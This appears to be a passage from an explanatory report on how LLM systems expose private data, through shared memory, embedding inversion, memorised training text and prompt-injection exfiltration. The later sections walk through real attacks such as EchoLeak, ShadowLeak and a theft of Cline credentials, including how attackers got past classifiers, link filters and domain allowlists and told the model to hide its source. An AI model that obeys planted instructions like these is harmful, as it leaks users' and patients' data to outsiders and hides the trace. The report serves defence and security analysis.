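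The search method also affected how many requests the attack extracted. The medical agent compared the spelling of requests by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. When the researchers switched it to embeddings, the attack extracted 20 to 27 requests, depending on the embedding model. Embeddings are still not a defence, because an attacker can vary the subject of a prompt as easily as its length.

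### How memory crosses between users and sessions

Keeping a separate memory for each user prevents this attack, because a stranger can't retrieve someone else's memories by asking a question. Gao and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic do this, although a malicious tool can still get an agent to send it the user's own memories.

Keeping users' data separate doesn't suit every deployment. Colleagues on a ward may want the assistant to remember what any of them has told it about a patient. *PiSAs* (2026) tested groups of agents working for different users. Agents with both private and shared memory scored 65.5% for completeness of work, against 58.9% for agents with no memory. But they also made information visible to the wrong party at a rate of 36.5%, compared with 11.0% for agents with no memory and 10.1% for those with only private memory, and privacy instructions alone didn't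 solve the problem.

A shared memory therefore needs permission checks on each note, not just on the store. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a case of incorrect authorisation, in which a service checked that each request came from the right tenant (organisation) but not whether the individual agent was allowed to read the note. Researchers made 164 attempts to read notes from the same tenant that the requesting agent shouldn't have seen. Asking for a note by its identification number worked every time, and searching for it worked 43.9% of the time.

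A more specific CWE entry, CWE-639, covers cases where someone gets past a check by supplying another user's identification number. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for agent memory, applies this entry to an attacker who guesses the number of another agent's note. Its software checks that the note belongs to the agent before changing anything. It also gives the same reply whichever check fails, which avoids the flaw in the login page that revealed usernames.

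Permissions can also be lost when the assistant writes a note. If a surgeon asks about Ines's letter and the assistant saves a summary, the summary doesn't carry the letter's access list. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) proposes recording who took part in the conversation that produced each memory and using that record to decide who may see the memory later. This works well for a private conversation, but a nurse who joins the ward next week may need a note from a conversation before they arrived.

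Even when each account has its own memory, information can reach the wrong person if a family shares one account. Ines might ask about her ulcer, and her daughter might later see the assistant mention it in an answer about dinner. The application can't prevent this by checking the account, because both use the same one.

A fact may survive in a summary or an old conversation after the note containing it is deleted. GateMem also tested assistants on facts that users had told them to forget. With the whole history in its context window, GPT-5.4 failed 2.3% of the hospital tests and 11.4% of the household tests. Yes-or-no questions easily got a weaker model to confirm a deleted fact.

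### Turning embeddings back into text

Some organisations keep or share embeddings because a list of numbers looks anonymous. Early research recovered only some of the words behind an embedding, but in 2023 Morris and colleagues recovered whole sentences with a method called vec2text. One model guesses the text. The software computes the embedding of that guess, and a second model compares it with the stolen embedding and revises the text. Repeating this brings the guess closer to the original. In their best result, they recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, according to Elaasar and Lopes (2026) in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*.

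Elaasar and Lopes tried the same method on newer commercial embedding models. They trained it on about 8.8 million short web passages, which took roughly 62 hours on five graphics processors for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They then tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, allowing at most five rounds of revision. Ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces, it exactly recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general ones from embeddings made by OpenAI's model, and 31.6% and 18.5% from those made by Mistral's.

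These results don't show that an attacker could recover half of a hospital's letters, because many of the health prompts may have been easy to guess from stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Real clinical notes can be much harder to recover. Liu and colleagues cite a test in which an off-the-shelf version of vec2text recovered almost nothing from unprotected clinical notes. An attacker who trained it on medical text might do better. Even a partly correct reconstruction can do harm if it includes a name and a diagnosis.

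To recover the original text, an attacker needs its embeddings and usually some access to the model that produced them. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares several methods, all of which need either that access or some leaked texts with their embeddings. ALGEN (2025) trains a text generator on the attacker's own embedding model, then learns a simple conversion from the victim's embeddings to the attacker's. Zero2Text (2026) needs no training beforehand. It uses a language model to suggest sentences and queries the victim's embedding model to find which ones have embeddings closest to the target's.

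In 2025, Jha and colleagues described a method that translates embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one. It requires a collection of the unknown model's embeddings, but not the texts behind them or access to the model. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret is therefore poor protection.

Other defences change the embeddings. Adding random noise makes the text harder to recover but can make the search less accurate. Encryption that preserves the distances between embeddings lets the search continue to work. In one study that Liu and colleagues cite, such encryption reduced the overlap between recovered and original text from 83 to 12 on a 100-point scale.

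The hospital should give embeddings the same access rules as the letters they came from. Its assistant has to copy the original passages into the context window, so the store may well keep the text beside the embeddings. A thief who copied both wouldn't need inversion to recover the text. If a database releases embeddings without checking the recipient's rights, the root cause is missing authorisation (CWE-862), and inversion affects only how much the recipient can learn.

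Deletion needs the same care because some databases only mark a deleted embedding as removed and leave it in the index. Liu and colleagues explain that an attacker who obtains the index may still be able to turn that embedding back into text until someone rebuilds the index.

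## When does text memorised in training count as exposure?

A hospital can put a permission check on a letter in a document store, or delete the letter, but it can't do either to the letter's text inside a model trained on it. Every user gets answers from the same weights, so if the model can reproduce a line about Ines, it may do so for anyone who sends a suitable prompt.

### Why models memorise

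Training adjusts a model's weights so that each token in a passage becomes slightly more probable after the tokens before it. The adjustment from one passage is usually tiny, and adjustments from billions of other passages blur it. Most of what the model retains is general, such as grammar or the fact that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, but it also retains some passages word for word.

Models are more likely to memorise a passage that is repeated in the training data, because all its copies push the weights in the same direction. Larger models also memorise more, because their additional weights can hold more detail about individual passages. According to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), earlier studies consistently extracted more text from larger models and from passages that appeared more often. Among similar languages, models also tend to memorise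 more from those with less training text.

A model tends to reproduce more memorised text when the prompt contains a longer passage from the original. The words "The patient was" could begin many sentences, so the model spreads its probability over many continuations. Fifty tokens copied from one letter would rarely appear in any other document, so the model gives that letter's next words a much higher probability.

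Memorisation can be useful, for example when a model has to quote a law correctly or give the dose of a rarely used drug. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that some memorisation helps models handle rare cases. But training makes the same kind of adjustment to a model's weights for a patient's phone number as for a drug's dose.

### Extraction as a probability

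The usual test for memorisation is called discoverable extraction. A researcher splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The model receives only the prefix, and the software picks the most probable token at every step. The passage counts as extracted if the output matches the suffix exactly.

This test allows only one attempt. Real chatbots usually pick tokens partly at random, and a user can send the same prompt many times. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what the test can miss, using the open model Pythia 12B. The model ranked the correct token first for the first 36 tokens of one suffix but second for the next, so always taking the top-ranked token led to different text. Sampling each token from the 40 most probable gave a 16.2% chance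 of producing the whole suffix.

Their probabilistic version of the test takes repeated attempts into account. If one sample yields the suffix with probability *q*, then *n* independent samples all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

For *q* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A tester who tries such a passage once will almost certainly miss text that someone who tries a thousand times will probably get. Reaching a 95% chance takes 2,995 attempts.

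A tester can calculate *q* by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the suffix, given the tokens before it, rather than generating thousands of samples. For a 50-token suffix, *q* is about 0.5% if every token has a probability of 90%, and about 61% if every token has a probability of 99%. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 samples for each, and the results matched.

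How much risk is acceptable depends on the information. A generic phrase does no harm even if the model produces it easily, but a phone number that appears once in a thousand attempts might, because an attacker can call each number the model produces to find the right one. A service can reduce this risk by limiting how many requests a user may send, but it can't limit people who run a downloaded copy of the model.

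### What researchers have extracted

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and selected 1,800 samples that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 of these came from the training data. According to *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), the extracted text included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and the researchers needed only to query the model.

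Two years later, Nasr and colleagues tested ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to answer questions rather than continue text. This training seemed to stop it from reproducing memorised passages, but the researchers used a simple, repetitive prompt to extract more than 10,000 of them for about $200.

Later studies extracted whole books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues tested whether several models that anyone can download had memorised text from a collection of books. The models hadn't memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could produce some of them almost word for word when given a short piece of the opening.

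Commercial chatbots have more safeguards against reproducing memorised text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. In their best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, counting only long stretches of nearly identical text. A plain request worked on Gemini and Grok, but the researchers had to get around refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1.

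These percentages can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each one. Most of their experiments, which covered 11 books in copyright, recovered no more than 10% of the text. Newer models have since replaced all four.

A famous novel is also an easy case for extraction because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web, whereas a patient's phone number may appear only once. But some of the text that Carlini and colleagues extracted came from a single document, so a rare passage isn't necessarily safe.

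### Personal data and fine-tuned models

Suppose a choir's web page lists Ines's email address, and a developer trains a model on that page. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which the model may have memorised the address:

- **Verbatim:** the model completes the address after receiving the exact words that precede it on the page.
- **Associative:** the model gives the address when someone asks about Ines by name.
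- **Extractable:** the address appears after a general request for some email addresses.

Extractable memorisation is the most worrying for a stranger's privacy, because the attacker doesn't need to know that Ines exists.

A correct answer doesn't always show memorisation. If Ines's address is her first name and surname at a popular email provider, a model could guess it without having seen the page. The paper therefore proposes an evaluation that controls for such cues. A correct phone number is better evidence, since a model can't work it out from a name.

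Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller collection of text, often a company's own. That text can contain personal data that the model has no reason to repeat. For example, if a hospital fine-tunes a model to assign billing codes to discharge letters, the model only has to output the codes, but the letters contain phone numbers. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* examines how memorisation of personal data that appears only in the inputs and is irrelevant to the task varies with language, task type, number of repetitions, model size and prompt length. A hospital should therefore test whether such a model outputs phone numbers, as well as whether it assigns the wrong codes.

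### Working passwords in public training data

Public web pages contain secrets that their owners never meant to publish. *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a search by Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked credentials. The company scanned the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that DeepSeek and many other developers use for training. Despite the article's title, the company didn't have access to DeepSeek's own training set.

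The archive held 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion pages. The software searched for text formatted like keys or passwords, tried to log in with each match, and counted only those that worked. It found 11,908 working secrets on 2.76 million pages, about one page in a thousand. Nearly 1,500 were keys for Mailchimp, an email marketing service. Developers had written these keys into the code of web pages, where any visitor could read them.

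The search shows that these secrets are in the training data, but not that any model can reproduce them. Models are more likely to reproduce secrets that are repeated. About 63% appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. Truffle Security contacted the companies whose users were most affected and helped them cancel or replace several thousand keys.

### Membership inference

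An attacker may learn something sensitive without extracting any text. Membership inference tests only whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on letters from its HIV clinic, an attacker who confirmed that a particular person's letter was among them would learn that the person is a patient there.

The attack works because a model tends to give a higher probability to text it was trained on. The attacker measures the probability the model gives to Ines's letter and compares it with an estimate for a model that wasn't trained on the letter. The estimate can come from a similar model trained on other data.

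This comparison is difficult for large models. A passage may appear only once among trillions of training tokens, so the difference is small. The models also assign high probability to ordinary sentences that were not in their training data. In 2024, Duan and colleagues reported that existing attacks on the Pythia models were barely better than guessing in most settings.

Some experiments have had better results, but a flaw in the test can explain high scores. If the records known to be in the training data are all older than the comparison records, an attack can score well just by telling old text from new.

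Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr raised a more basic objection, also in 2024. Proving that a model was trained on a record requires knowing how often the test would give a positive result for a model that wasn't. Measuring this properly means retraining the model without the record, which is rarely affordable for a large model.

These objections matter most for single records in huge training sets. A model trained several times on the same few thousand letters is probably easier to attack.

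### Is memorised text sensitive?

Extracting memorised text from a model isn't always exposure in CWE-200's sense. A model that reproduces *Harry Potter* may infringe copyright, but no policy restricts who may know what is in the book.

Personal details on a public page are harder to judge. Suppose Ines lists her phone number on her choir's public page so that other singers can reach her. A model that repeats the number reveals nothing people couldn't already find. But giving it to anyone who asks about her takes it out of the setting in which she shared it, which would be a violation under contextual integrity.

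According to Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft European guidance, making data public doesn't amount to consenting to its collection for training. But this rule is about who may collect the data, while CWE-200 concerns who may see it. Publishing a number on an open page comes close to authorising everyone to see it, so while the page is up, a model that repeats the number probably doesn't cause an exposure under CWE-200, though it may cause a privacy problem.

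If Ines later deletes the number from the page, new visitors can no longer find it, but a model trained on the old page might still produce it. There is a good case for calling this exposure, because she has withdrawn the permission that publication implied. It is reasonable to criticise the developer for having no way to act on the deletion, but not for training on a page that was public at the time.

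A working password in a web page's code is public only by mistake. Its owner never authorised strangers to have it, so a model that reproduces it exposes it, just as the page did. The owner can fix this by cancelling the password, which makes the memorised copy useless without any change to the model.

Memorised text most clearly counts as exposure when it comes from a private record used in fine-tuning. If a hospital's assistant for patients was fine-tuned on discharge letters and shows one patient a line from another's letter, the hospital has exposed the other patient's information, just as it would have if a search had retrieved the wrong letter.

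### Which of CWE-200's routes fits?

MITRE's three routes assume ordinary code, but no line of code in the hospital's assistant inserts another patient's memorised details into an answer.

For a fine-tuned model, the insertion route still fits reasonably well. Somebody wrote code that copied the letters into the training set, knew that patients would receive the model's answers, and could have removed the identifying details first. The insertion happens during training, whereas it usually happens when the assistant replies.

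A developer may not know that a phone number is among the billions of web pages used for training. If the model outputs it, the exposure is better described as the result of another mistake, such as a missing filter or a failure to remove thousands of copies of the same page.

The open-access route fits poorly because the weights don't store the letter as a separate item whose permissions the hospital could have set. It fits better if the hospital leaves the weights file on a public server, where strangers can download it and search for memorised text as many times as they like.

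### Does the model itself contain personal data?

CWE-200 requires an observer, so weights that no unauthorised person can use or copy don't expose anything. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, raises the further question of whether the weights are personal data even when nobody is using them. If they are, a company that merely stores a model has duties under the GDPR, and Ines could ask the company to erase her data from it.

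In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the data protection authority of Hamburg, a German state, argues that models don't store personal data. For example, a model processes the name Mia Müller as the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights represent how such fragments relate to one another. The authority argues that, unlike a vehicle identification number, these fragments and relationships don't refer to a particular person.

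The authority accepts that people have made fine-tuned models reproduce training data. But it argues that such attacks may not count as a realistic means of identifying anyone under European case law, because they take so much work and may be illegal. It also points out that an attacker needs the original training data to tell a memorised detail from an invented one. In its view, people can still demand the correction or deletion of personal data in a system's inputs and outputs, but not in the model.

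The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a different view five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and that information can relate to a person even in a form only machines can read. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting personal data from its weights or obtaining it through queries, even by accident, is insignificant. Authorities have to decide this case by case, and may require less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one.

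The extraction experiments support the EDPB's position. The argument about fragments would also apply to an ordinary text file, which stores a name as a series of numbers that mean nothing individually. The important question is whether someone can recover the name. Two of the four models that Ahmed and colleagues tested reproduced text from the book when asked to continue it, without any attack. An attacker can also check an extracted phone number by calling it. Hamburg's authority is right that nobody can rebuild the whole training set from the weights, but that does not protect Ines if somebody can recover her record. Its better argument is that a model can produce a true detail by chance, so a single correct answer is weak evidence that it memorised the detail.

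Other German institutions have also moved away from Hamburg's position. The federal data protection authority, BfDI (2025), acknowledged that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, a German court found that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (July 2026) offers a general test for whether information inferred from a dataset depends on one person's records. The test compares two versions of the dataset, one with that person's records and one without. If the inference works only when the records are included, the dataset relates to that person. Applying this test to a large language model would mean training it twice, so cost is as much of an obstacle as it is for membership inference.

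### Removing duplicates and filtering

Repetition makes models more likely to memorise a passage, so developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates before training. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about ten times less often and needed fewer training steps.

Removing duplicate pages still leaves a phone number repeated if it appears in a hundred different texts. Developers may also repeat good sources on purpose. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), Google gave some sources more weight than others when it trained VaultGemma, a model designed for privacy, and could include a single document up to seven times.

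Filtering removes the sensitive text itself. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another July draft, suggests that developers exclude websites that typically contain certain kinds of personal data and filter the data they collect. These filters make the same mistakes as the redaction software a nurse might use on a letter, but on a much larger scale. A filter that finds 99% of a million phone numbers still leaves 10,000 in the training data. A stricter filter would remove more of them, but it would also remove more hotline numbers and names of public officials that should stay in the data.

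Better filtering can also reduce memorisation of personal details that the filter misses, according to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), which cites Borkar and colleagues. However, they also found that removing some people's details can lead a model to memorise other people's instead. A developer who removes one person's data on request should therefore test for other people's details too.

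Developers can also filter out answers that match the training data, which doesn't require retraining the model. However, *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* describes how Ippolito and colleagues got around a filter that blocked every exact copy. They asked for the text in a slightly different style, and the model still output the memorised information.

### Unlearning

The reliable way to remove a record after training is to retrain the model without it, but retraining a large model for each removal request costs far too much. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper methods, known as unlearning, which adjust the existing weights so that the model no longer produces the record.

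It's hard to tell whether unlearning has worked. Suppose it lowers the probability that the model produces Ines's phone number in one attempt from 10% to 0.1%. A tester who tries a few prompts will probably miss the number and conclude that it is gone. But by the formula above, someone who makes 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance of getting it. A different prompt might also work better than the ones the tester tried.

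Adjusting the weights can also damage the model, since the same weights help it answer unrelated questions. Hamburg's authority warns that adjusting particular parameters puts the model's overall functioning at risk. According to Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the EDPB acknowledges in its draft on web scraping that developers can't yet easily make a model unlearn something. For now, keeping a sensitive record out of the training data is much safer than relying on removing it later.

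### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies with a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any single part of the training data can affect the finished model.

Let *M* be a training procedure that involves some randomness. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in one unit, such as one letter. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

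Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

Suppose *D* includes Ines's letter, *D′* doesn't, and *S* is the set of models that would give her phone number when given a certain prompt. Without her letter, training might produce such a model by chance one time in a million. If ε is 2, including the letter can raise that probability to at most e² (about 7.4) in a million, plus δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases that exceed the limit. The guarantee also limits membership inference, because an attacker who sees the model can't reliably tell whether the letter was in the training set.

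The standard way to achieve this is to calculate, at each training step, how each example would change the weights, shrink any change that is too large, and add random noise. Each step uses a very large batch of examples so that what they have in common stands out from the noise.

When Google published VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest openly released model trained with differential privacy from the start, with a billion weights. Its privacy guarantee has ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google tested it on about a million training passages, giving it 50 tokens from each and comparing its output with the next 50. Google found no memorisation, even when allowing for small differences. The earlier Gemma models, trained without differential privacy, all showed some memorisation.

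The guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. If Ines's number appears in seven sequences, ε for all seven together is 14, which loosens the limit to a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. This guarantees her almost no protection, although Google's test suggests that the model memorises much less than the guarantee permits.

VaultGemma is much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, a similar model trained normally. It answered 11.2% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B and 6.0% for the largest GPT-2 model. Google estimates that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

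A hospital could use differential privacy only for fine-tuning, which would protect its own letters but not the model's original training data. This too has a drawback, as Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* using GPT-J 6B, an older open model. They fine-tuned the model on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 124 about AI that were newer than its original training data. The model then wrote articles from the titles, and software checked each claim against the real article.

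For the AI articles, the software judged 37.7% of claims correct when the researchers fine-tuned the model without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning. The drop at ε = 16 wasn't statistically significant. But human readers checked a sample. In the more accurate articles, they found support in the source for 54% of claims without differential privacy and only 32% with ε = 16.

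The noise makes the model less certain of the next token, so it may write something false instead of leaving the fact out. In further tests, a fact had to appear several times in the training data before a privately trained model learned it. This protects a phone number that appears once, but the model may also get a drug dose wrong if only one letter mentions it. If the hospital wants its assistant to use a particular patient's letter, it should have the assistant retrieve the letter after a permission check instead of training the model on it.

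## How do tool calls and displayed output carry data to outsiders?

A permission check keeps another patient's letter out of Ines's answers. But if an assistant's user is allowed to read the letter, the check doesn't stop the assistant from sending its contents to someone who isn't.

Suppose the hospital gives its nurses an assistant that can search patients' letters and the ward's email. A stranger emails the ward a notice about discharge paperwork that looks routine but contains instructions for the model. Nobody opens it. Later, a nurse asks the assistant what follow-up Ines needs. The search finds both Ines's discharge letter and the stranger's email, since they are about the same subject, and the application copies them into the context window. The model follows the instructions in the email and adds an image to its answer, with Ines's diagnosis in the image's web address. When the nurse's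 browser loads the image, it sends that address to the stranger's server. The nurse sees an ordinary answer, perhaps with a broken image, while the stranger can read the diagnosis in the server's log without ever having logged in at the hospital.

This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions come from material the model reads rather than from its user. According to Microsoft (2025), the material can be anything an attacker can influence, including a web page, a shared document or the result of a tool call. The instructions may be invisible to people, for example white text on a white background. Security researchers call the last step, getting the data out, exfiltration.

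### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data this way. The system has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker can influence, and it can communicate with the outside world. Taking away any one of them would have protected Ines:

- **No private data:** if the assistant could search only the hospital's public leaflets, the image's address would contain nothing worth stealing.
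- **No untrusted text:** if it could search the letters but not email from outside, the stranger's instructions would never reach the model.
- **No way out:** if the application displayed answers as plain text and the assistant had no tools that send anything, the diagnosis would stay on the nurse's screen.

If the route for sending data out is removed, the injection in the stranger's email could still make the model give the nurse a wrong answer about Ines's tablets, but no outsider would learn anything from it.

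The conditions can be met across separate requests. If the assistant saves a note based on the stranger's email, it may follow the email's instructions days later, in a conversation that doesn't involve email. The conditions can also be spread across products. Many assistants now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets users combine tools from different suppliers. A user might add a tool that reads private files and another that opens web pages, and neither supplier would know about the combination.

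### The ways out

People usually want an assistant because it can work with private data and outside text, so of the conditions for a leak, the route by which data leaves is often the easiest to remove. It is also easy to overlook, because many ordinary functions can carry data.

| Way out | How the data leaves | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The browser requests the image from an address that contains the data | Nothing |
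| Link in an answer | The address contains the data | Click the link |
| Web request by a tool | The agent opens a page or runs a search, with the data in the address or search terms | Nothing, unless the application asks for approval |
| Email or chat message | The agent writes to the attacker, or to a place the attacker can read | Nothing, unless the application asks for approval |
| Commit, which is a saved change to code | A coding agent copies private text into a public code collection | Nothing, unless the application asks for approval |
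| Message to another agent | The other agent receives the data and may be able to send it out | Nothing |
| Visible use of a tool | An outsider sees whether the agent used the tool, which can reveal one bit | Nothing |

Where a request comes from affects who can detect it. In 2025, researchers demonstrated the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. An email with hidden instructions made the agent find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from the agent on the provider's side, so it might not appear in any record on the user's computer or company network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after the researchers reported it.

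### EchoLeak

The best documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack began with an email and needed no click from the user. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same assistant that also began with an email and made Copilot search the user's inbox, but the user had to click a link to send the data. Microsoft fixed that earlier flaw in July 2024.

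In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the research group Aim Labs describes a vulnerability it found in Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. Anything in Copilot's context window could leak, including the whole conversation so far and the documents it had retrieved. The attacker only had to send the victim an email. The victim didn't have to open it, but did have to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. To make that more likely, the researchers wrote a long message covering many common office topics.

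Four protections failed in turn:

1. A classifier was supposed to recognise prompt injections before they reached the model. The researchers worded their instructions as if for the person receiving the email and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let them through.
2. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers. Its filter recognised the usual way of writing a link but not a less common one, which also worked for images.
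3. The browser would load images only from a list of approved sites, which Microsoft set in what web developers call a content security policy. The list included a Teams service that would fetch any address on a user's behalf. The image pointed to Teams, and Teams passed the request to the attacker's server.
4. Copilot normally mentions the sources it has used. The email told it not to mention this one, so the victim had little chance of tracing the odd answer to its cause.

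Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft fully fixed it in May. The fix was made on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install. They also mention reported options to limit Copilot's use of external messages, and later changes that strip less common links and embedded images from external content.

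Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers, according to Ravia. An assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists exploitation as "none". An attack could still have gone unnoticed, but the stolen data would have passed through Microsoft's own Teams service, which probably gave the company a better chance than usual of finding traces.

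The record lists two severity scores out of 10 for the flaw, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores reflect that an attacker could cause a serious loss of confidentiality over a network without an account or any action by the user. Microsoft's score is higher because it also counts effects beyond Copilot itself and a small loss of integrity (unauthorised changes to data).

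### The same pattern in 2026

In June 2026, the security company Varonis published *SearchLeak*, which describes another attack on Copilot, this time on its enterprise search. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained search terms, which Copilot treated as instructions to search the victim's mailbox and put the title of an email into an image address. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished writing. By then the browser, which displayed the answer as it arrived, had already requested the image. The list of approved sites failed in almost the same way as before, except that Bing's image search, rather than Teams, relayed the request. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* mentions no reports of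 active exploitation.

The EchoLeak team, now part of Cato Networks, later found three more attacks that needed no click and named them ReLeak. An unread email could make Copilot send data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and that the researchers knew of no real attacks that used them. In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made".

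Agents that can run programs can leak data in more ways than a chat window can. By default, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only a short list of websites, which included Anthropic's API. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could still steal files. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes how the injected instructions included the attacker's own Anthropic API key. The agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account, where the attacker could download them.

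The developers of Cline, a coding assistant, used an AI bot to sort the problem reports that anyone can post on GitHub. According to AgentWiki's *lethal trifecta*, in a real attack someone put instructions for the bot in the title of a report and went on to steal the credentials for publishing Cline's software, which led to the release of a malicious version. The bot met all three conditions because it read strangers' text, ran where secrets were stored and could execute commands.

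Confirmed thefts like this seem to be rare. OWASP put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks, although it wouldn't have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few reach a public database. That is plausible but hard to check, and criminals may also still have easier ways to steal data.

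### Why exposure is the consequence

The EchoLeak record has the title "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", but Microsoft tagged it CWE-74, the entry for injection, and not CWE-200. This follows MITRE's rule of tagging the mistake and not its impact. The title describes the loss to the victim, and the tag describes the flaw that caused it. (CWE-1426 and CWE-1427 are newer entries written for language models.)

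If Copilot had been able to delete files, the same injection might have destroyed data without exposing any. Copilot read only what the victim was entitled to read, yet tagging the record as CWE-200 would also suggest looking for a missing permission check. Copilot was a confused deputy, like the compiler that overwrote the billing file. Ravia makes a similar comparison, to an unprivileged program that uses a privileged one to reach protected data.

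Willison lists more than a dozen products with flaws of this kind since April 2023, and says that nearly all the vendors responded by blocking the route the data had taken, which leaves the cause in place. Microsoft doesn't regard an injection as a vulnerability unless it has some effect on security. This is a sensible way to set priorities, because nobody has a reliable way to stop models from following instructions in what they read. But it also helps explain why researchers keep finding new attacks on the same products, since the model can still be made to look for another route after each repair.

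Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack whatever the model does. Attackers can keep trying to get past a probabilistic defence, such as the classifier that missed the EchoLeak email. If a classifier catches 95% of attempts and its misses are independent, an attacker who sends 50 different emails has a 92% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

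### Restricting destinations

A list of approved destinations is a deterministic defence, because the browser or network blocks every other destination regardless of what the model writes. The failures above happened because the lists included services that could pass data to an attacker. Teams and Bing belong to a trustworthy company, but both would fetch an address supplied by a stranger. Anthropic's service was also on a list, and the attacker could receive data there through their own account. A designer therefore has to ask who could receive data through an approved site, as well as who owns it.

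Lists also go out of date. In 2025, researchers found that Salesforce's Agentforce, a set of agents for sales and customer service, could still load images from a domain whose registration had expired. They registered the domain and received customer data on their own server. Salesforce corrected the list and added a control on the links its agents could produce. A year later, according to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026), another set of weaknesses exposed customer data through DNS, which computers use to look up the numerical address behind a website's name. An attacker who runs the DNS server for a domain can see the names looked up in it, so a secret placed in a name can leak through the lookup alone, before any connection to the website.

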